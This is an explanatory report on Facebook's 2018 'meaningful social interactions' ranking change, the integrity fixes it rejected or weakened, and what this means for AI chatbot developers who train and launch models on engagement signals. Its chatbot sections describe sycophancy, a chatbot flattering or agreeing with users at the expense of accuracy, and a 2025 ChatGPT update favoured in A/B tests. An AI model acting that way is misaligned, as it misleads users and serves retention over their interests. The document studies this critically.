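# Facebook's trade-offs between integrity and engagement as a precedent for AI chatbots

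## What is being compared?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would change the ranking of posts in users' feeds to favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a metric that awards points for likes, reactions, comments and reshares. Three years later Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. In them, employees reported that the ranking was helping divisive and false posts to spread. They proposed remedies, but managers rejected some because people might use the product less.

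Companies that develop AI chatbots face a similar choice. They can count how often people come back, how long they talk and which answers they like, and use those counts to train a model and to decide which version to release. But a chatbot that people enjoy may still serve them badly, for example by flattering them or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests, which researchers call sycophancy. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has publicly compared OpenAI with Facebook, and the comparison raises two questions. Which of Facebook's organisational dynamics (the ways goals, tests and approvals steered its decisions) recur among AI developers? And where does the analogy fail because chatbots or the companies behind them differ from Facebook?

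### How a ranked feed works

Friends, groups and pages produce far more posts than anyone reads. *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm* (Facebook, 2021) reports an average of more than 1,000 candidate posts per user per day, for more than two billion users. The software first gathers everything new since the user's last login, plus some older posts the user has not yet seen, and checks whether any measures against harmful content apply. A lightweight model then cuts the list to about 500 posts. For each one, larger models estimate the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results into a single score and sorts the posts by it. A last pass breaks up runs of similar material, such as several videos in a row.

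Leaving out the subscripts for user, post and time, the score is

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

where each Y is the predicted probability of one kind of action and each w is the weight on that action. Facebook illustrates this with a user named Juan, who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to share the article. Some invented numbers show what the weights do. Say Juan has a 20% chance of liking the video and a 1% chance of sharing it, against 10% and 4% for the article. If a like and a share both carry a weight of 1, the video scores 0.21 and the article 0.14, so the video comes first. If a share carries a weight of 5, the video scores 0.25 and the article 0.30, and the order flips. Juan has not changed, and neither have the predictions.

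Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description updated in June 2026, gives the same sequence for posts from accounts a user follows. A separate system handles suggested posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Engagement here means whatever users do with a product that the company can count, such as likes, comments, shares, messages sent and time spent. Retention means whether users come back, which companies usually measure by daily or weekly active users. Engagement is rarely a company's ultimate goal. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that feeds predict it because the system gets feedback on every post it shows. A company may also care about advertising revenue, retention and perhaps civic goals, but these don't help an algorithm decide which post to show one person at one moment.

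Ranking by predicted engagement does raise use. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarised a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven major platforms. Among the public evidence they cite is a group of Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. Those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. (The ranked feed on the other side of that comparison contained more than engagement predictions, so the whole gap is not down to them.)

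Integrity work was Facebook's name for efforts to reduce harmful, false or manipulative content and behaviour on the platform. Its tools include removing posts and demoting them, which means placing them lower in people's feeds so that fewer people see them. Small demotions can have large effects on posts that spread from person to person. In a simulation in Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a 10% cut in the chance of a user seeing a post barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut shrank its reach tenfold. Demotion also works against the engagement score, since it pushes down posts that the models predict people will click on or share. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality. They did not find this everywhere, but many thought the effect was large where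 they did.

### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A chatbot writes each answer afresh rather than ranking existing posts, and its developer influences those answers mainly through post-training, the stage after initial training in which examples, preferences and rewards shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the procedure for ChatGPT. Staff first train the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, which are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

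OpenAI adds that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the resulting behaviour. This weighting is the closest thing a chatbot has to the weights in a feed's formula. But a feed applies its weights each time someone opens the app, whereas the weighting used in post-training changes the model itself. A developer who regrets it has to retrain the model, go back to an earlier version or patch the behaviour with written instructions.

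Training also produces more than one candidate, so the developer has to choose among them. OpenAI says a candidate for ChatGPT went through automated tests of ability, hands-on testing by experienced staff, and safety evaluations. The company then gave it to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and their patterns of use.

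Developers vary in how openly they pursue engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and openly states that the goal is to improve user engagement. These characters are companion chatbots, which offer friendship, romance or entertainment more than help with tasks. OpenAI, whose main product is a general assistant, describes its interest in engagement more cautiously. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a spokesperson says the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

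### Tests and launch decisions

Companies use A/B tests to decide what to release in both feeds and chatbots. They give a changed product to randomly chosen users and compare them with users who keep the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond ordinary noise is the effect of the change. Meta typically gave each version of its character model 10% of traffic and read the results after a week.

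A week is too short to detect some effects, so a company can keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older version for months or years. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Narayanan also points to harms that no experiment of this kind can detect, however long it runs, because the method assumes that what happens to one user does not affect another. If a feed damages an election, the damage reaches people in both groups, so comparing the groups does not reveal it.

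The launch criterion is the set of test results a change must show before release. Its omissions matter too, because a company can measure a problem carefully and still have no rule that stops a launch over it. At OpenAI in early 2025, safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track general progress.

### Four ways to maximise a metric

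Critics who say a company "maximises engagement" and the company that denies it are often talking about different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective. The table lists them, with an example of each for feeds and for chatbots.

| Level | Role of the metric | Feed example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline goal | A target for a whole company or team | The number of people who use Facebook each day | A 5% rise in ChatGPT's daily active users by the end of 2025, a goal in an internal memo that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report |
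| Holdback goal | A team's target over 6 to 12 months, which it measures against a holdout | Less severe bullying on Instagram than in a holdout group, a comparison that the company made in 2020 | Hypothetical: more daily use than in a group that stays on last January's model all year |
| Launch goal | A result that counts for or against releasing one change, usually after one to two weeks | The change in clicks, posts viewed and quality scores | The change in how many people use Meta's AI characters and how much, over seven days |
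| Weight in the formula | A term in the score that the software itself uses | The weight on a predicted comment | The weight on thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT's training |

The chatbot example of a holdback goal is hypothetical, but there is a real need for one. Nie and colleagues show that engagement with Meta's characters rose over the months after launch, and they caution that the model updates do not account for all of the rise. Keeping a group of users on the first public version would have shown how much of the rise the updates did account for.

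One dispute about Facebook shows how easily the levels are confused. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a 2022 Gizmodo article by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, denied to Congress that getting people to spend more time on their feeds had ever been Facebook's goal. The article contrasts this with the company's warnings to investors that a fall in engagement could seriously harm its revenue. The two statements are in tension but do not strictly conflict, because a company can decline to set a topline goal for time spent and still depend on engagement for its income. Neither statement reveals which metrics Facebook used to decide launches, or how much weight its ranking gave a predicted comment.

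The same gap can exist at a chatbot developer. A company can truthfully say that no reward signal in training relates to return visits and still select for retention through its launch goal, if its staff train several versions and release whichever one brings the most people back the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report something close to this at OpenAI. Four employees told them that the version that stood out in A/B tests before an April 2025 update was one that users preferred and were more likely to come back to daily.

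A company's formula doesn't reliably reveal its ultimate aims either. Platforms often want the weights that maximise long-run retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to calculate them. Doing so by experiment would require many large, long experiments. Records of past behaviour are plentiful but misleading, because people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways the data don't capture. So a team may give comments a heavy weight based on little more than an informed guess about what keeps people coming back.

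### Frances Haugen and the documents

Outsiders know about these choices at Facebook largely through one person. Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, told the US Senate that she had worked as a product manager at large technology companies since 2006, including Google, Pinterest and Yelp. She joined Facebook in 2019 after someone close to her was "radicalized online". She was lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. Her main accusation was that Facebook repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and public safety and "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits". She also accused it of misleading the public about what its own research showed.

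The documents became public in stages. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) reports that Haugen filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which published a detailed investigation. She was interviewed on *60 Minutes* two days before she testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021 (Common Dreams, 2021). Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which a consortium of news organisations obtained, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune on 25 October. In 2022 Gizmodo began publishing the files themselves in batches, with outside experts to review and redact them. The second batch, of 37 files, deals with ranking and includes several internal notes on the MSI metric. Gizmodo held back two parts of that series because they contained sensitive information about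 the company.

Facebook disputed this account. It called the material "a curated selection out of millions of documents", pointed out that Haugen had not worked directly on many of the problems she described, and said that it had spent $13 billion and had more than 40,000 people working on safety. The complaint about selection has some merit, but nobody outside the company can test it without the rest of the files. It matters less for a write-up of an experiment and its results than for one employee's opinion, and the collection contains both. For example, in a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that ranking had removed almost any downside to adding friends and so had made friendship on Facebook mean less. Cameron and colleagues note that other employees disagreed in the comments.

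## What did Facebook change in its feed in 2018, and what followed?

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced one of the biggest changes it had ever made to its feed. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, set out the plan in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The ranking would still use reactions, comments and shares, but it would now also predict which posts users would want to discuss with their friends, and move those up. Posts from friends and family would take priority over public content, so Pages (the accounts of publishers, businesses and public figures) would lose reach. Pages whose posts people didn't react to or comment on could lose the most. Mosseri also said Facebook would go on demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Even so, publishers could tell from the announcement that they now needed comments.

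### Two reasons for the change

Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to improve users' well-being. In a post reported by Fortune (2018), he told users that his product teams would stop focusing on relevant content and start "helping you have more meaningful social interactions". He cited research that passively consuming media on Facebook, notably video, was worse for people than interacting with each other. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the business would benefit in the long run.

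Employees also discussed a less public reason for the change, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Hagey and Horwitz reported this in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, using the documents that Haugen had disclosed. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect the growth of video and other professional content.

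The two reasons are compatible. In an internal training video, one employee connected them, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But Facebook built its metric mostly out of counts, which are enough to tell whether people are commenting more, whereas a company that wants to improve well-being has to find out whether people are better off.

### How the points worked

According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report from October 2021, the News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and then had a little over a month to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict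 how many further posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflect how well each kind of feedback keeps people posting, which is closer to the company's internal motive than its public one.

Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told CNN that the surveys looked quite limited because the internal note about them did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook answered that "significant" research had gone into the metric and that it had tested the metric at several strengths on some users before launch.

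Under the resulting system, a like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5, as did a reshare with no added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. To count as significant, a comment needed at least about five different words, while a message or reshare needed either that or a photo or video. (Metz reports that an RSVP to an event earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

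Two invented posts show what this scoring rewards. A wedding photo gets 200 likes, 20 "love" reactions and 10 significant comments, for 200 + 100 + 300 = 600 points. A complaint about cyclists gets 30 likes, 40 "angry" reactions, 10 plain reshares and 60 significant comments, mostly from people arguing with each other, for 30 + 200 + 50 + 1,800 = 2,080 points. The complaint scores more than three times as high as the photo, although it drew only 140 actions against the photo's 230. Even if the photo's interactions all come from friends and count in full, and the people arguing about cyclists are all strangers to one another, the discount for strangers only reduces the complaint's score to 2,080 × 0.3 = 624. The word threshold also favours the argument, because "Congratulations!" is too short to count as a significant comment.

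Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a way of measuring the change's success. Such a measure tallies what all users did, while the weights in a ranking formula apply to predictions about one user, so the two can differ. At Facebook they seem to have been close. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that the ranking algorithm itself treated a reaction as worth five likes and a reply as worth up to thirty. Using much the same numbers to order the feed and judge the result is risky, because a mistake in those numbers then looks like success.

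### Downstream MSI

The ranking formula predicts what one user will do with a post. Downstream MSI also moved a post up in that user's feed if Facebook calculated that other people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. Suppose Ana follows a Page that has just posted an accusation against a politician.

1. When Ana opens the app, the system estimates how likely she is to like the post, comment on it or reshare it.
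2. It also estimates how many comments and reshares the post would draw further along, from her friends, their friends and so on.
3. It adds a value for that second estimate to the post's score in Ana's feed.
4. The post moves up, so Ana is more likely to see it and pass it on. The same boost then applies in the feeds of the people she passes it to.

Suppose the accusation scores 2 on Ana's own likely behaviour, and her cousin's news about a job scores 3. If the downstream estimate adds 4 to the accusation and 0.5 to the job news, the accusation ranks higher, 6 to 3.5, even though Ana is more likely to interact with her cousin. The change was meant to bring friends together, but many of the interactions it rewards take place among people Ana has never met. In Facebook's surveys before the launch, many users had already put a low value on having their posts reshared, and saw a reshare as something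 between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

Facebook researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and colleagues later proposed removing the downstream boost. Large boosts could also cancel out demotions. According to Merrill and Oremus, a data scientist found in 2019 that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Even if Facebook demoted a post with a billion points by halving its score, the post could still appear at the top of the feed.

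### What Facebook's own measurements found

Hagey and Horwitz report that in internal tests from August 2018, time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments continued to fall, but more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Metz quotes a more favorable assessment from November 2019, in which employees wrote that MSI had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including interactions between users, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts conflict on time spent, unless time on the feed rose while total time on Facebook fell. They agree that daily use rose, so the change improved retention at least, although Zuckerberg had framed it as a sacrifice.

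Relying on MSI did not work everywhere. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

Users were less pleased than the retention figures suggest. Data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. One part of the change did work as promised. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

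Data from outside the internal documents also show a turn in engagement. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) used counts that Facebook supplies to researchers for widely shared links. They found that engagement with popular US news sites fell until the end of 2017, then rose until early 2020. Other sites followed a similar path. They stress that they can't separate the effect of the ranking change from the effects of outside events such as the 2018 midterm elections.

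### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach people. Peretti wrote that MSI ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions" and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

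He had an interest in saying so, because BuzzFeed depended heavily on Facebook and its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But Facebook's staff checked, and in a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", an employee reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The pattern also held when the analysis included 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and a provocative article may attract both clicks and angry comments however the feed is ranked. It does show that a publisher had something to gain from provoking people. The employee expected some publishers to do so, and compared Facebook's position to feeding people fast food.

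In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw compared engagement with 35 leading US outlets before and after the January 2018 update. The gap in engagement between articles from less reliable and more reliable outlets had been stable, but it jumped in favour of the less reliable ones at the time of the update. Shaw attributes this to users seeing more from people like themselves. That explanation is less convincing than the jump itself, because the update also rewarded comments and reshares directly. At about the same time, Facebook introduced a separate change to favour trusted news sources. Shaw takes that change into account, but it makes the effect of MSI harder to isolate.

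Fraxanet and colleagues suggest how rewarding comments could do this. For each post they see, users at the political extremes comment and click "angry" more often than moderates do. Giving comments more weight therefore raises the ranking of the posts those users read, which are more partisan and, especially on the conservative side, less reliable. Those posts then get more comments, which raise them further. In their data, the partisan gap in news reading and the share of clicks going to low-quality sites both rose somewhat after the 2018 change and then declined gradually. Both rose again in 2020, when engagement was falling, so engagement and low-quality news do not always rise together.

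The mix of posts changed too. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) examined posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. The political share of those posts was 15.5% higher than forecast from earlier trends in the first year after the 2018 update, and 22.1% higher by the fourth, while the number of political posts barely changed. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the update filtered out non-political posts. However, they counted what pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, so a simpler reading is that non-political pages posted less once fewer people saw their posts. They also warn that later events, including the pandemic, may have affected the estimates.

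The most quoted evidence concerns political parties. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had shifted from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. *Whistleblower*, CBS News' *60 Minutes* interview with Haugen, quotes another passage, in which parties complain that the change was leading them "into more extreme policy positions".

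This is weak evidence about how much the algorithm changed politics. The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and neither news report mentions a count of the posts. A party that has become more negative has a strong incentive to blame Facebook. The report also came less than two months before elections to the European Parliament, when campaigns tend to turn negative anyway. For Spain, Hagey and Horwitz cite a firm's finding that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before MSI existed. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), a study of six countries including Poland, found that negative news posts drew fewer reactions and comments than other news posts, especially when they were about politics.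 A party's attack on a rival differs from a news outlet's negative story, and the results varied widely between outlets, but the finding is a reason not to assume that negativity always increases engagement.

The parties' statements are better evidence of what they believed Facebook rewarded than of what it actually rewarded. Parties in several countries described the same incentive and admitted to conduct that reflected badly on them. Their belief mattered whether or not it was accurate, because parties that expect attacks to reach more people will write more of them.

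Facebook publicly denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions. It also told Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Both statements can be true even if, as the data scientists had written, the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. The research on well-being favoured contact with other people. As a proxy for that contact, MSI counted comments, reactions and reshares, which a quarrel produces at least as readily as a friendly conversation. Facebook ranked posts and judged its own progress by such counts, so a metric adopted in the name of well-being ended up rewarding anger.

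### The "angry" reaction

One of the weights applied to the five reaction emojis Facebook introduced in 2016. From 2017, its ranking counted each as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and signalled stronger feeling. Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". An employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." Merrill and Oremus trace what followed.

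| Date | Weight of one reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 for every reaction |
| 2018 | 4 for every reaction |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 for every reaction |
| September 2020 | 0 for "angry", 2 for "love" and "sad" |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the *Washington Post* made too much of anger, when Facebook had given all five emojis the same weight. That is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook set out to promote rage, and the totals support it. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At five points each, the angry clicks would have been worth about 2.1 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion for "love". Angry clicks had the most influence on the posts where they clustered, and in 2019 data scientists found that they were "much more frequent"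 on political and health misinformation.

The reactions kept their equal weights even after that. From July 2019 employees circulated proposals to cut the weight of "angry", "wow" and "haha", all of which were more common on toxic posts. The company dropped a worldwide version just before launch. A staff member later attributed this to caution about valuing some emotions more than others. But weighting them equally was also a choice, and it meant Facebook misread at least some users. Zuckerberg had once suggested in a public comment that people use the angry face to show dislike of a post, although clicking it would bring them more posts like it.

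Further research in 2020 found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Metz reports that staff asked the communications department that summer whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for angry reactions would be "more externally defendable", and settled on 0. After the change in September, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and company data scientists found that the change had not affected activity on Facebook.

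## Which fixes did Facebook reject, weaken or adopt?

Cutting the weight of the angry reaction to zero did not reduce activity on Facebook, so that fix did not conflict with the company's metrics. Some other proposals threatened engagement, because people might comment and reshare less or open Facebook less often. Others threatened Facebook's claim to political neutrality, because they would affect some parties and publishers more than others, namely those that spread more false and hostile posts. Refusing a measure for the sake of neutrality may also be a mistake, but it is not evidence that Facebook put engagement ahead of integrity.

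The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported several cases in 2020, based on internal documents and mostly unnamed sources. Haugen's documents added others in 2021.

| Proposal | Effect in tests | Main objection | Outcome | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit deep reshares (2019) | Fewer inflammatory posts in two countries | None reported | Facebook used it in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia | Haugen's documents |
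| Remove downstream MSI from civic and health posts | Less false content | None reported | Facebook adopted it in spring 2020 | Haugen's documents |
| Remove downstream MSI from all posts | None reported before the decision | Engagement | Zuckerberg declined to "go broad" in April 2020 | Haugen's documents |
| Demote pages that recycle viral posts | No significant impact at first, according to Facebook | Unclear benefit | Staff set it aside after Zuckerberg's feedback in April 2020 | Haugen's documents |
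| Demote "bad for the world" posts strongly | Fewer objectionable posts, fewer sessions | Engagement | The team switched to a milder version, which Facebook approved | Reporting in 2020 |
| "Sparing Sharing" | None reported | Fairness to publishers | Zuckerberg approved it with 80% less weight | Reporting in 2020 |
| "Correct the record" for all false news | Less effective than hoped, according to Facebook | Neutrality, which Facebook disputes | Policy executives vetoed it | Reporting in 2020 |
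| Demote "hate bait" on pages | None reported | Neutrality, which Facebook disputes | Facebook limited it to groups | Reporting in 2020 |
| Prioritise "high quality" news (2019) | None reported | Neutrality | Facebook dropped it | Haugen's documents |
| Stop using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts | Not reported separately | None reported | Facebook adopted it in 2021 | Facebook's announcement and later leaks |

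### Slowing down reshares

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. In a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, he wrote that harmful content could go viral, "often before we can catch it and mitigate its effects". Such a limit does not require anyone to judge whether a post is true.

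The limit would also affect false posts more than ordinary ones. Social Media Today quotes a study in which 38% of views of link posts containing misinformation and 65% of views of photo misinformation came after two reshares. For content from Facebook Pages in general, the figure was about 20%. But the limit would not apply to most views of false links, which came earlier in the chain.

Hagey and Horwitz do not report a decision on this memo, but Facebook did use the idea in places where it feared violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, reported that demoting posts after two or more reshares had reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Staff planned a month-long test in most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. They would compare this demotion with a speed limit on fast-moving reshares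 and with removing the downstream boost for shares from all posts. Besides misinformation and inflammatory content, they would measure the effect on engagement, using MSI and sessions, which they called "core growth metrics".

Facebook's best-known refusal concerned the downstream boost, which ranked posts higher if they were likely to draw comments and shares as people reshared them. Early tests showed that weakening the boost for civic posts (those on political and social issues) and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. In April Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, briefed Zuckerberg on a proposal to extend it to other kinds of post. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues afterwards. She said he was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

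This is the clearest documented case of Zuckerberg putting engagement first, although it is Stepanov's summary of what he said, and Zuckerberg did not rule out a launch that left MSI intact. That condition was hard to meet because MSI counts comments and reshares, which the boost was meant to increase. A fix that reduces resharing will almost always lower MSI.

Limiting the change to civic and health posts also left gaps, because the software first had to recognise a post as civic. The staff who planned the *Big Levers* test wrote that the civic classifier missed many posts in at-risk countries, so they wanted to remove the boost from everything there.

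Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to limit the damage. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety." Her statement is hard to reconcile with Stepanov's memo, unless "safety" covers only posts that break Facebook's rules.

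There was also a technical case against measures of this kind. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who later became the first author of the workshop paper on ranking, made it in an internal note called "On De-Amplification" as he left Facebook in December 2020. He wrote the ranking score as

V = γ₁ × upstream + γ₂ × downstream

where "upstream" is the value of what the user will do with the post and "downstream" is the value of what others will do after a reshare. De-amplification lowers γ₂ for every post, harmless ones included. If Facebook's aim was as much engagement as possible with as few bad posts as possible, Cunningham argued, it should demote posts according to how likely they were to be bad. For the same level of engagement, a blanket penalty would leave more bad posts in the feed. He also expected teams to work around it, because he believed Facebook still counted downstream engagement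 in full when it judged experiments. An engineer who found another way to promote the suppressed clickbait would see engagement rise and have a case for launching the change.

A colleague replied that Facebook's detection of misinformation was "awful" in many cases, so staff could not simply demote it more. Cunningham's argument depends on classifiers working reasonably well. The case for a blanket measure is strongest where classifiers work badly, and staff said that included many of the countries most at risk of violence.

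Facebook also set aside a proposal that its staff expected to carry little business risk. In November 2021, Time used Haugen's documents to report on pages that built large audiences by reposting material that had already gone viral elsewhere, a tactic staff called "manufactured virality". These pages accounted for 64% of page-related misinformation views but only 19% of all page-related views. In April 2020, apparently at the briefing that Stepanov described, staff proposed demoting the pages. They said demotion would not reduce daily visits or likes, and that Facebook already had a rule against the tactic but enforced it inconsistently.

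After hearing Zuckerberg's feedback, the staff prioritized projects with "a clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Time that researchers had pursued the idea and were free to continue, and that initial results showed no significant impact. Some researchers had noted that the idea might lower MSI, but nobody gave that as the reason for setting it aside. At the same meeting Zuckerberg approved several other suggestions, including demoting posts for individual users based on their own feedback.

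### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a fix that Facebook weakened because people were using the site less. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to judge widely seen posts bad. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, then demoted those posts. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often.

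An internal summary that the reporters saw reads, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved this version.

Roose and colleagues don't say how much sessions fell, so it's unclear how much use Facebook was protecting. They also don't describe an executive rejecting the stronger version. According to the summary, the fall "motivated us to try a different approach", which suggests that the team dropped that version before anyone senior had to reject it. The finding about widely seen posts has separate support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis from 2020 in which users judged posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, to be worse for the world than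 average.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with the summary, in which the metric that fell was sessions and the team weighed the drop against a benefit. He added that the people who spoke to the newspaper had no decision-making authority, but this does not affect the written summary.

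Tom Cunningham wrote in his note on de-amplification that the demotion was incoherent because it tried both to reduce objectively bad content and to follow users' preferences, and these aims conflicted. He thought staff described such projects as serving users because it was "difficult to get sign-off" on simply demoting misinformation more. The workshop paper also mentions former employees who claim that Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because its answers tracked other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was partly a way to make a misinformation demotion easier to approve.

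Lost engagement also counted against changes that had little to do with false news. One researcher tested turning off video autoplay in the feed. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the researcher thought doing this worldwide might be good for well-being, but "difficult" because of the immediate losses in MSI and longer sessions.

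Project Daisy was a plan to hide the number of likes on other people's posts. A discussion paper for the Shorenstein Center, *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), reports that tests on Facebook and Instagram lowered measures of revenue, advertising and engagement, but also made likes less important to teenagers and improved their well-being. But an internal Instagram study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found only a 2% drop in negative social comparison and no effect on general well-being.

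Project Daisy also shows that a company can release a fix but lose nearly all of its effect by making it opt-in. According to a 2021 internal document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when the counts were hidden by default.

### Neutrality and fairness to publishers

"Sparing Sharing", which met a different objection, was meant to reduce the spread of posts that the most active accounts disproportionately favoured. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who became head of the feed's integrity team in January 2017, wanted the change because, under Facebook's metrics, someone who interacts with 1,500 posts has more influence on the ranking than someone who interacts with 15. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that the most active accounts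 were far more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. The change would most affect posts popular with the far right and far left, and data scientists thought it would also help against spam and foreign manipulation.

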